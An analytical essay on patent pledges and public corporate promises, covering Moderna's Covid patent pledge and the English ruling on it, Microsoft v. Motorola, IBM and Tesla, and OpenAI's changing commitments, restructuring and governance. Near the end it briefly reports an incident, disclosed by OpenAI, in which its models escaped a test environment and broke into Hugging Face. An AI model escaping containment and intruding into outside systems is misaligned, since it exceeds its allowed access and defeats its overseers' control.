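A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. A licence is normally a contract between the owner and a particular user, often in return for a fee. A pledge is a public statement addressed to anyone who fits its description. In *Patent pledges as portfolio management tools*, the American law professor Jorge Contreras (2025) defines pledges as voluntary public commitments to limit the enforcement of patents without direct compensation. Users don't have to negotiate or sign anything, but they have no document naming them if the owner changes its mind.

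In *Patent Pledges* (2015), Contreras sorted pledges into four types by companies' motives for giving up patent rights. Some want other companies to adopt a technology, some want to help solve a shared problem, some want to reassure critics or regulators, and some are being charitable. He argued that courts should enforce a pledge if other companies are likely to rely on it, because they may build factories or design products that depend on it.

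Moderna, an American company developing an mRNA vaccine, said in its pledge that it felt "a special obligation" to help end the pandemic. Its president, Stephen Hoge, gave Bloomberg Law a more practical reason: investors had started to notice that Moderna's patents might apply to other companies' vaccines (*Moderna Won't Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic*, 2020). Moderna gave up little at the time, because it had no product on the market and suing another vaccine maker during a pandemic would have looked terrible.

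### Moderna's pledge and its revision

On 8 October 2020, before Europe or the United States had authorised any Covid-19 vaccine, Moderna (2020) announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against anyone making a vaccine to fight the pandemic. It also offered to license the patents for the period afterwards, but did not explain how anyone would know that the pandemic was over. The statement ended with a warning, which American listed companies routinely add to press releases, that its forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees".

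By March 2022, Moderna had made more than 825 million doses. On 7 March, Moderna (2022) updated its pledge. It said it would never enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents against companies manufacturing in or for 92 low- and middle-income countries, if the vaccines were solely for use there. In other countries, it wrote, supply was "no longer a barrier to access", and it expected companies using its technology to respect its patents. The update made the pledge permanent in the poorer countries and ended it in the richer ones, where Moderna could make much more money.

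That August, Moderna began suing Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, first in the United States and Germany and then in Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium. Reported sales of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, Comirnaty, exceeded $75 billion from 2021 to mid-2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*, so even a small royalty would be worth a lot.

### What the English court decided

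Two High Court judges in London heard different parts of the British case. Richard Meade found that Pfizer and BioNTech had infringed one valid Moderna patent, and that a second patent was invalid. Richards (2024), in *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc*, ruled that the pledge excused the infringement, but only until Moderna withdrew it.

| | When the pledge ended in Britain | Reason | Length |
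|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | July 2021 | Britain had more vaccine than it needed | 9 months |
| Court | 7 March 2022 | Moderna withdrew the pledge | 17 months |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 5 May 2023 | The WHO ended its emergency | 31 months |

Moderna argued that the pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, because they were already developing a vaccine and thought they were using their own technology. Richards disagreed, because Moderna had addressed the pledge to anyone making vaccines against the pandemic and had mentioned that other vaccines were in development.

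He also rejected Moderna's idea that the pandemic could end in one country at a time, which he thought a reasonable reader would find contradictory. But he found no clear end date in the pledge. If he had to choose between the two sides' definitions, he would have chosen the date when the WHO ended its emergency.

Whether Moderna could withdraw its promise mattered more than the date. Under British law, using a patented invention infringes the patent only if the owner has not consented. Richards reasoned that a patent is essentially a right to sue, so a promise not to enforce it amounts to consent. Consent does not require a contract, but without one the owner can withdraw it, and Moderna did not have to give notice.

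Pfizer and BioNTech therefore argued that Moderna had made a contract offer that any company could accept by making a vaccine, much as someone accepts a reward offer by returning a lost watch. The judge applied the contract law of Massachusetts, where Moderna is based, and found no offer because Moderna had disclaimed any promise and left the end date vague.

Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted an offer either. Before the pledge, they had started their main trial and agreed in July 2020 to supply Britain with 30 million doses, and they conceded that they had not relied on the pledge. A company does not necessarily accept an offer by making a vaccine it was going to make anyway.

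The two companies also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under American federal law. This argument failed because a temporary promise not to sue does not permanently waive a right. Even if the promise had been a waiver, Moderna could have withdrawn it before anyone changed their plans because of it.

Richards still thought the pledge was useful, because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a proper contract if asked. A company that needed certainty should therefore have asked Moderna for a signed contract.

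### Did the judge give the small print too much weight?

Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomed the finding that the pledge had legal force but thought the judge gave the disclaimer far too much weight. Companies use such wording because a 1995 American law protects them from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. The disclaimer almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking about its patents. If other courts follow the ruling, companies could withdraw many pledges at will, including those that telecommunications and computing firms depend on.

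The judge knew where the disclaimer's wording came from and called it largely boilerplate. But it mentioned Moderna's "stance with respect to enforcement and licensing", so it is hard to call it unrelated to the pledge. Contreras is more persuasive about the ruling's consequences. A listed American company has good reason to attach this disclaimer to almost any announcement about the future, and under the ruling, doing so releases it from its promises.

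Contreras also thinks that Pfizer could have proved reliance, because it would have charged more for the vaccine if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. This is plausible for later contracts, but less so for the British deal of July 2020, which came before the pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech chose not to argue reliance in London.

On the verdict scale, Moderna narrowed its pledge. It gave other manufacturers 17 months of protection and has not sought damages for that period. It had a reasonable argument that the pledge had served its purpose in Britain, where 91 percent of people had received at least one dose by February 2022. But it had promised protection for as long as the pandemic lasted, so rivals in rich countries could fairly say it broke that promise when it withdrew protection there while the WHO's emergency was still in force.

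### Where the cases stand in 2026

Most of the later rulings concern whether Moderna's patents are valid. In August 2025 the English Court of Appeal upheld the patent that Meade had found valid. 11 South Square's *Modernatx, Inc. v Pfizer Ltd* explains that Pfizer's appeal was about whether the invention was new and not obvious, so the court did not revisit the pledge. Moderna can use separate proceedings to seek damages for infringement after 7 March 2022, unless Pfizer and BioNTech win a further appeal.

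Other European decisions have been mixed. A court in The Hague found the same patent invalid in December 2023, while one in Düsseldorf ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to pay damages in March 2025, as BioSpace reported in *Moderna Wins UK Patent Battle Against Pfizer and BioNTech*. The European Patent Office upheld that patent at first instance, and BioNTech appealed. Moderna permanently lost its other patent in January 2026, when the office dismissed its appeal in *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA)* (2026).

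A US patent office board found two of Moderna's patents invalid, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). Moderna's US lawsuit was still going in February 2026, when BioNTech sued Moderna over its newer vaccine (Insurance Journal, *BioNTech Sues Moderna for Patent Infringement Over COVID Shots*, 2026). Pfizer and BioNTech have raised the pledge in the US case too, so a court there may take a different view of it.

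CureVac, a German company that BioNTech bought in December 2025, sued Moderna in 2026 over ten mRNA patents. In its response, Moderna itself complained of a broken promise not to assert patents, as ip fray reported in *Moderna calls itself the "true innovator" in response to CureVac* (2026).

### Making the vaccine without Moderna's know-how

Moderna's pledge did not include know-how. On the day Moderna announced it, Doctors Without Borders (2020) pointed out in *Moderna's decision to not enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* that other manufacturers would need know-how and technology as well as freedom from lawsuits.

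The WHO ran into this problem in 2021, when it backed a programme in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna and Pfizer declined to share their methods, so Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, had to work out how to copy Moderna's vaccine from published information, with help from scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand. Researchers at Stanford University had published the vaccine's genetic sequence after reading it from drops left in used vials. But Afrigen could not learn from the sequence how to wrap the mRNA in tiny particles of fat, or how to do this reliably in large batches.

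Afrigen had a laboratory-scale version of the vaccine by early 2022. WHO officials thought help from the original makers could have saved a year or more. The emergency ended in May 2023, before the South African vaccine was ready for use, but the programme went on to train manufacturers in other countries.

The pledge was still of some use to Afrigen, which chose to copy Moderna's vaccine partly because Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents. After the March 2022 revision, the pledge would protect Afrigen if it made vaccine for export to the 92 countries, but not if it supplied its own country, South Africa, which is not one of them.

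### Microsoft v. Motorola

Promises to license patents on fair terms have fared better in court. They usually concern technical standards, the specifications that let different companies' products work together. A patent is standard-essential if a company cannot follow the standard without using it.

Standards create a version of the commitment problem. Before engineers settle on a standard, they can often choose between rival technologies, so a patent owner has good reason to promise reasonable terms. Once companies have built millions of devices around the standard, they cannot easily switch, and the owner can demand much more. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise in advance to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. Contreras (2014), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, counts these promises as pledges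 because owners make them before any formal licence exists, to get the market to invest.

Motorola made such promises to the International Telecommunication Union and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about its patents on H.264, a standard for compressing video, and 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. In October 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of each finished product for each set of patents. Microsoft calculated that this would cost it more than $4 billion a year, and sued for breach of contract in Seattle the next month.

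In April 2013 Judge James Robart set the rates himself, along with the range that he would have considered reasonable:

| Patents | Motorola's demand on a $200 Xbox | Court's rate | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 video | $4.50 | 0.555 cents | 0.555–16.389 cents |
| 802.11 Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 3.471 cents | 0.8–19.5 cents |

Robart imagined how the two companies would have negotiated if both had taken the promise seriously. Motorola could charge for what its inventions contributed, but not for the extra value they gained because everyone had to use the standard. For video, he looked at a patent pool, in which many owners license their patents together. Motorola would have earned about 0.185 cents per unit from the pool. Robart estimated that the other advantages of membership were worth twice that amount, for a total of 3 × 0.185 = 0.555 cents per unit.

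That September, a jury found that Motorola had breached its commitments and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million. About $11.49 million covered the cost of moving a Microsoft warehouse from Germany to the Netherlands, which Microsoft did because Motorola was asking a German court to ban sales of Microsoft products. The rest was for legal fees. A federal appeals court upheld both the rates and the damages in July 2015.

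Microsoft was not a party to Motorola's promises, so it sued as a third-party beneficiary. Robart ruled in 2012 that Motorola's letters formed contracts with the standards bodies, and that these contracts were meant to benefit any company that built products to the standards. In its first appeal, Motorola conceded that Microsoft could enforce the promise Motorola had made to the telecommunication union.

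Motorola said its demand was only an opening bid, and that the standards bodies expected companies to negotiate. Robart agreed that an opening offer need not be reasonable, but said it had to be made in good faith. The jury evidently thought Motorola had not acted in good faith.

Courts elsewhere have reached similar results on other legal grounds. In 2020, in *Unwired Planet v Huawei*, the UK Supreme Court approved an English judge's decision to set the terms of a worldwide licence, based on a promise to a European standards body under French law. But these cases are expensive, and a smaller beneficiary probably could not have paid for almost five years of litigation, as Microsoft did.

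### IBM and Tesla

In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 listed patents against open-source software, whose source code anyone may inspect and reuse. The promise was irrevocable, except against anyone who sued over open-source software. IBM also wrote that it intended developers and users to rely on the promise, which is almost the opposite of Moderna's disclaimer.

In March 2010 IBM wrote to TurboHercules, a small French company that wanted to let customers run IBM's mainframe software on ordinary computers using an open-source program called Hercules. IBM attached a list of 106 patents and 67 patent applications that it thought such a program might infringe. Two of the patents were among the 500 in its pledge. When campaigners noticed, an IBM spokesperson said the pledge was for "qualified" open-source developers and questioned whether TurboHercules was one.

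The pledge had no such condition. IBM soon reaffirmed that it would not sue any open-source software over the 500 patents, and the dispute never produced a court ruling on the pledge. IBM kept its promise, which the published list of pledged patents made hard to break. But the pledge did not cover the other 104 patents on IBM's list.

In June 2014 Tesla promised not to "initiate patent lawsuits against anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology" (Contreras 2014, *Tesla Motors and the Rise of Non-ICT Patent Pledges*). Elon Musk, its chief executive, did not define "good faith", but Tesla later published a demanding definition. A company loses its protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, challenges a Tesla patent, sues anyone else over a patent on electric vehicle technology, or sells a "knock-off" product.

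Relying on Tesla's patent pledge could cost a carmaker with valuable patents or brands of its own more than an ordinary licence would. Tesla describes the pledge as irrevocable and legally binding, but also says it is neither a licence nor a waiver. No court appears to have decided what that combination means.

### Which features the courts relied on

Both Moderna and Motorola described their beneficiaries clearly enough for courts to identify them. As a result, Pfizer and BioNTech got 17 months of protection, but not a contract. Vague terms did not necessarily defeat a pledge. Robart worked out the price that Motorola had never named. Moderna's pledge had no end date, and Richards would have preferred the WHO's date if he had needed one. Uncertainty about the date counted against the pledge mainly because it suggested Moderna had not meant to make a binding offer.

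Two other differences seem to have mattered more. Motorola made its promise to standards bodies that wanted it before they adopted a standard, and industries then built products relying on it, whereas Pfizer and BioNTech admitted that they would have made their vaccine even without Moderna's pledge. Moderna also said that it was not making a promise. Different courts decided the two cases under different laws, so another judge might weigh these features differently.

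Proving reliance is hard for the people a broad pledge is meant to help. A small manufacturer may start work after reading that a patent owner will not sue, but never record that the pledge was the reason. In *A Market Reliance Theory*, Contreras proposed that courts presume that the market as a whole relied on a pledge, so that each user would not have to prove it. He has also called for a public registry where users could find the exact terms of pledges. Even then, a company could register a pledge that it was free to withdraw, so users would still have to check the terms.

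## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, 2015–2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has said since 2015 that advanced AI should benefit humanity as a whole. This is a promise to everyone, whereas Motorola made its licensing promise to an identifiable group of companies. OpenAI made its promise years before it had anything valuable to withhold, and it now keeps most of its know-how secret, so it is a closer test of the commitment problem than most of the historical cases. The outcome is not yet known, because the largest part of the promise depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

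### The founding statement and a private email

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its most definite offers were to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It was vaguer about products, writing only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

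That is how the statement reads on OpenAI's website now, but readers in 2015 saw a version with the phrase "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it with those words on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them a day later. Dropping "safely" hardly helps OpenAI, since the word would have excused some of its later secrecy.

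OpenAI promised on an early version of its website that it would "not keep information private for private benefit." It expected to keep some technologies private in the long term, but only because of safety concerns.

The founders were already planning to become less open. In an email that Internal Tech Emails dates to 2 January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, responded to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves extremely fast. He told Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". VentureBeat quotes the rest of Sutskever's sentence, where he called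 sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

This email is valuable because there is otherwise little evidence that promises to share attract staff or money. It shows that at least one founder expected openness to attract researchers and expected to reduce it later. His stated reason for reducing it was safety rather than profit, and he still thought everyone should get the benefits. But people who joined OpenAI for its openness could not have known about the exchange, which OpenAI (2024) published eight years later, when Musk was suing the company.

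OpenAI's backers gave much less than the $1 billion that the founding statement said they had committed. Musk had pushed for a large number to avoid "sounding hopeless" and had offered to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

### The Charter and the cap on profits

In its 2018 Charter, which is still on its website, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce one.

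The Charter also warned that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, so part of Sutskever's reasoning was now public.

The Charter's most specific commitment is that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. It left this commitment out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to index.vn, but it has not withdrawn the Charter.

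By March 2019, OpenAI had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed, and it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which is also when they would most want to remove it.

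On paper, the cap was a much firmer commitment than the founding statement. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' and employees' interests conflicted with the mission.

The cap was weak because the same board controlled both the company and the nonprofit that benefited from the cap. If the board gave up the nonprofit's claim, hardly anyone outside could object except a state attorney general. OpenAI had also reserved the right to change the details: "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years.

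### Growing secrecy and a breach outsiders could not see

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon became one of the best-known companies in the world. In March 2023, its technical report on a new model, GPT-4, gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

OpenAI had always reserved the right to withhold information for safety reasons, but not for competitive ones. It therefore appears to have broken its early promise not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could argue that helping rivals would also have made AI less safe by speeding up a race, but this argument could justify almost any trade secret. Its looser promise to encourage publication is better described as narrowed than broken, since OpenAI still publishes some of its research.

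Readers could see what the GPT-4 report left out, but they had no way to check whether OpenAI kept a promise it made in July 2023. That month it set up a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, as the team was breaking up, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. His sources were unnamed people familiar with the team.

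That promise was about safety, not sharing, but it shows how a developer can break a promise without outsiders noticing. OpenAI does not publish how it divides up its computing power, so only its staff saw the shortfall, and they took months to speak up. A promise to give outsiders a fixed share of that computing power would be just as hard to check without an auditor.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control of the company to dismiss Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The nonprofit had the legal power to overrule the business, but could not use it when the staff and the largest investor opposed the board.

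### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Former employees and charity-law experts protested, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, began reviewing the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still intended to remove the profit cap.

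OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held 47 percent. All of them now own ordinary stock, with no limit on their returns.

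In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. He said the Foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience" (protecting society from harm caused by AI). He gave no deadline for spending the money.

Altman had said in May that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong competitors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* objects that competition makes a company's profits less likely to reach the cap, so keeping it would have cost investors little. The article infers that investors fought the cap because they now saw a real chance of reaching it.

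OpenAI promised that all returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. That promise counts as broken on the verdict scale, because OpenAI cancelled it when keeping it began to cost something. Unusually, OpenAI gave the nonprofit something valuable in exchange. Whether it was enough depends on how well OpenAI does.

### When would the cap have paid the nonprofit more?

Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total value V to everyone with a claim on it. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under the cap. The nonprofit would have received nothing until they had been paid in full, and then everything above C:

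V − C, when V is greater than C.

With its new stake it receives

0.26 × V.

The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so that

V = C / 0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

If OpenAI ends up worth less than about 1.35 times the total capped claims, the nonprofit gets more from its 26 percent stake than it would have under the cap. Above that point, it would have gotten more under the cap, and the gap grows by 74 cents with each extra dollar of OpenAI's value. OpenAI never published the total capped claims, so the table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion.

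| Total value | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new stake pays the nonprofit something in ordinary outcomes, but in return the nonprofit gives up most of the gain in extraordinary ones. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The old cap would pay the nonprofit more on average if the chance of the larger figure were above about 4 percent. A cautious charity might still prefer the stake, which it can start spending now.

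Critics focus on outcomes in which OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, because OpenAI's promise was about these. Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to suggest that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the profit cap, nearly all of that value would have gone to the nonprofit. With a 26 percent stake, the nonprofit would get about $8 trillion.

This comparison leaves out several factors. The Foundation's percentage will fall as OpenAI issues new shares, and at 20 percent the break-even point would be 1.25C. If The Economist was right that the cap would rise each year, C would have grown, which makes the old structure look less generous. The comparison also excludes the value of the nonprofit's control of the company.

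The Foundation also holds a warrant that would give it extra shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Its original stake implied a total value for OpenAI of about $500 billion, so it would receive the extra shares only if OpenAI were worth more than about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that at $5 trillion they could be worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". If they were worth $500 billion, the Foundation would have $1.8 trillion in the table's fifth row, still less than half of what it would have received with the cap.

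Most importantly, this leaves out that the cap might have kept investors away and made OpenAI smaller. If OpenAI would have been worth $2 trillion with the cap, the nonprofit would have received $1 trillion. For a 26 percent stake to be worth as much, OpenAI would have to be worth about $3.85 trillion without the cap, nearly double. That could happen if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money, but it is a lot to expect from a change in investors' terms.

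### What the attorneys general secured

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's. The Foundation keeps a special class of shares that gives it the power to remove the company's directors and the sole power to appoint them. The directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

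These conditions are stronger than the 2019 arrangement in one respect, because someone outside OpenAI can now enforce specific terms. Disputes go to a California court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

But the conditions mostly concern safety and governance, and they do not require OpenAI to give away a set amount by a set date. The memorandum also states that it contains all the terms the parties agreed on, so the attorney general could not use it to enforce the $25 billion commitment OpenAI announced a day later. State law still requires the Foundation to use its assets for its charitable purpose, but a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity leaves the board a great deal of choice.

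The Foundation's power over the company is also limited in practice because their boards overlap. Initially, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A director who wanted the Foundation to overrule the company would mostly have to persuade colleagues to reverse their own decisions. The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second Foundation-only director within a year.

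Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the old and new structures in November 2025. It found that the attorneys general had preserved some important powers, but the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI once OpenAI developed it. OpenAI has therefore narrowed its promise of nonprofit control.

### Microsoft's rights and the shrinking mission statement

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board could therefore withhold the most valuable technology from OpenAI's largest investor.

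The companies removed this protection in two steps. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). An independent panel, rather than OpenAI's board, would verify any claim to have built AGI. A verified claim still affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

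In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The software developer Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, two months after both companies said it was unchanged. Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive, so OpenAI can now sell all its products through other cloud providers, which may help spread them more widely.

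OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit when it seemed remote and gave up that arrangement as it came to seem close, which fits the commitment problem. In a 2026 interview, Altman predicted that by the end of that year OpenAI would have built something that met his own standard for AGI, at least for internal use.

OpenAI has made its mission statement much shorter. American nonprofits describe their mission in their annual tax filings, and Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings. In 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 filing describes the mission in one sentence, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

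Most commentary on this change was about the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, argued in Fortune that without any mention of safety, it would be hard to hold either board accountable for it. Without any mention of sharing AGI's benefits, it would also be hard to hold them accountable for that. If one company made nearly all the money from AGI but everyone got slightly better medicine, AGI would arguably have benefited all of humanity, even though its benefits were not evenly distributed.

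The new sentence is barely a promise by the test that Thomson and colleagues use for election pledges. OpenAI's more recent statements are just as hard to test. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and say that everyone should have an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity it creates, but they do not say how large a share, or when.

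### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later started a competing AI company, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had accepted his donations for a charitable purpose and then turned the charity into a business. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

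OpenAI answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. By its account, in 2017 he asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused him of quoting selectively from a conversation in which he had discussed turning the nonprofit into a corporation.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time ran out was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported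 the jury's answer.

The court therefore never decided whether the founders' emails and statements had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken it. Many legal analysts had thought Musk's case was weak, so OpenAI might have won on those questions too.

The time limit on suing is a problem when a company narrows its promises gradually. OpenAI took ten years to move from its founding statement to ordinary stock, and it could defend most of the individual steps as reasonable. A donor who sues after the first step has little harm to show, but one who waits until the pattern is clear may be too late. Musk had donated to OpenAI and could afford a trial, whereas most of the people OpenAI has promised to benefit have no realistic way to bring a case.

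### A review of OpenAI's compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how well OpenAI had met the conditions set by the attorneys general. Its writers come from two advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, but they credited OpenAI on several points.

| Rating | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can still appoint and remove directors |
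| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the first annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission |

The largest group is "presumed compliant", meaning that the reviewers saw no sign of a breach but usually could not check. For example, the contract that gives the safety committee its power over the company is not public. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they scored companies' commitments to the White House, but gave no credit where they found no evidence.

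The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to new models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

The reviewers worried most about an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The reviewers argue that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented this, which raises doubts about whether it was putting the mission first. They acknowledge that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, and they admit not knowing what the safety committee was told. They also found no sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company.

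Two conditions had deadlines about a month after the review. OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director or published its first annual report. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### OpenAI's defence of its record

OpenAI's strongest argument is that it could not have built anything worth sharing as a pure charity. It concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, writing in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Since donors had given it about $135 million in total, some kind of for-profit arm was probably unavoidable.

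This does not show that OpenAI had to remove the cap. Obsolete quotes Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, who argued that a limit of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" fundraising. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defended the restructuring as lawful and, Obsolete reports, said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role. Investors who had put in $26.6 billion could also have asked for their money back if OpenAI had kept the cap. So by 2025 the cap did threaten OpenAI's funding, mainly because OpenAI had accepted money on the understanding that it would remove the cap.

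OpenAI has done much better at sharing products. In 2024 it said that hundreds of millions of people were using the free version of ChatGPT, and in October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in total. Unlike GPS, ChatGPT costs more to provide with each additional user, because OpenAI pays for the computing power behind each answer. OpenAI has so far kept this part of its promise. However, free access also brings in customers, and OpenAI can restrict it at any time, as Celera could with the data on its own servers.

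OpenAI cannot take back its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In August 2025 it released two, called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They were less capable than the models it was selling at the time, so OpenAI gave up relatively little by releasing them.

### The Foundation's grants and the planned stock market listing

The last part of OpenAI's defence is the size of its Foundation, now the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably through the warrant. It started the year with about $14 million.

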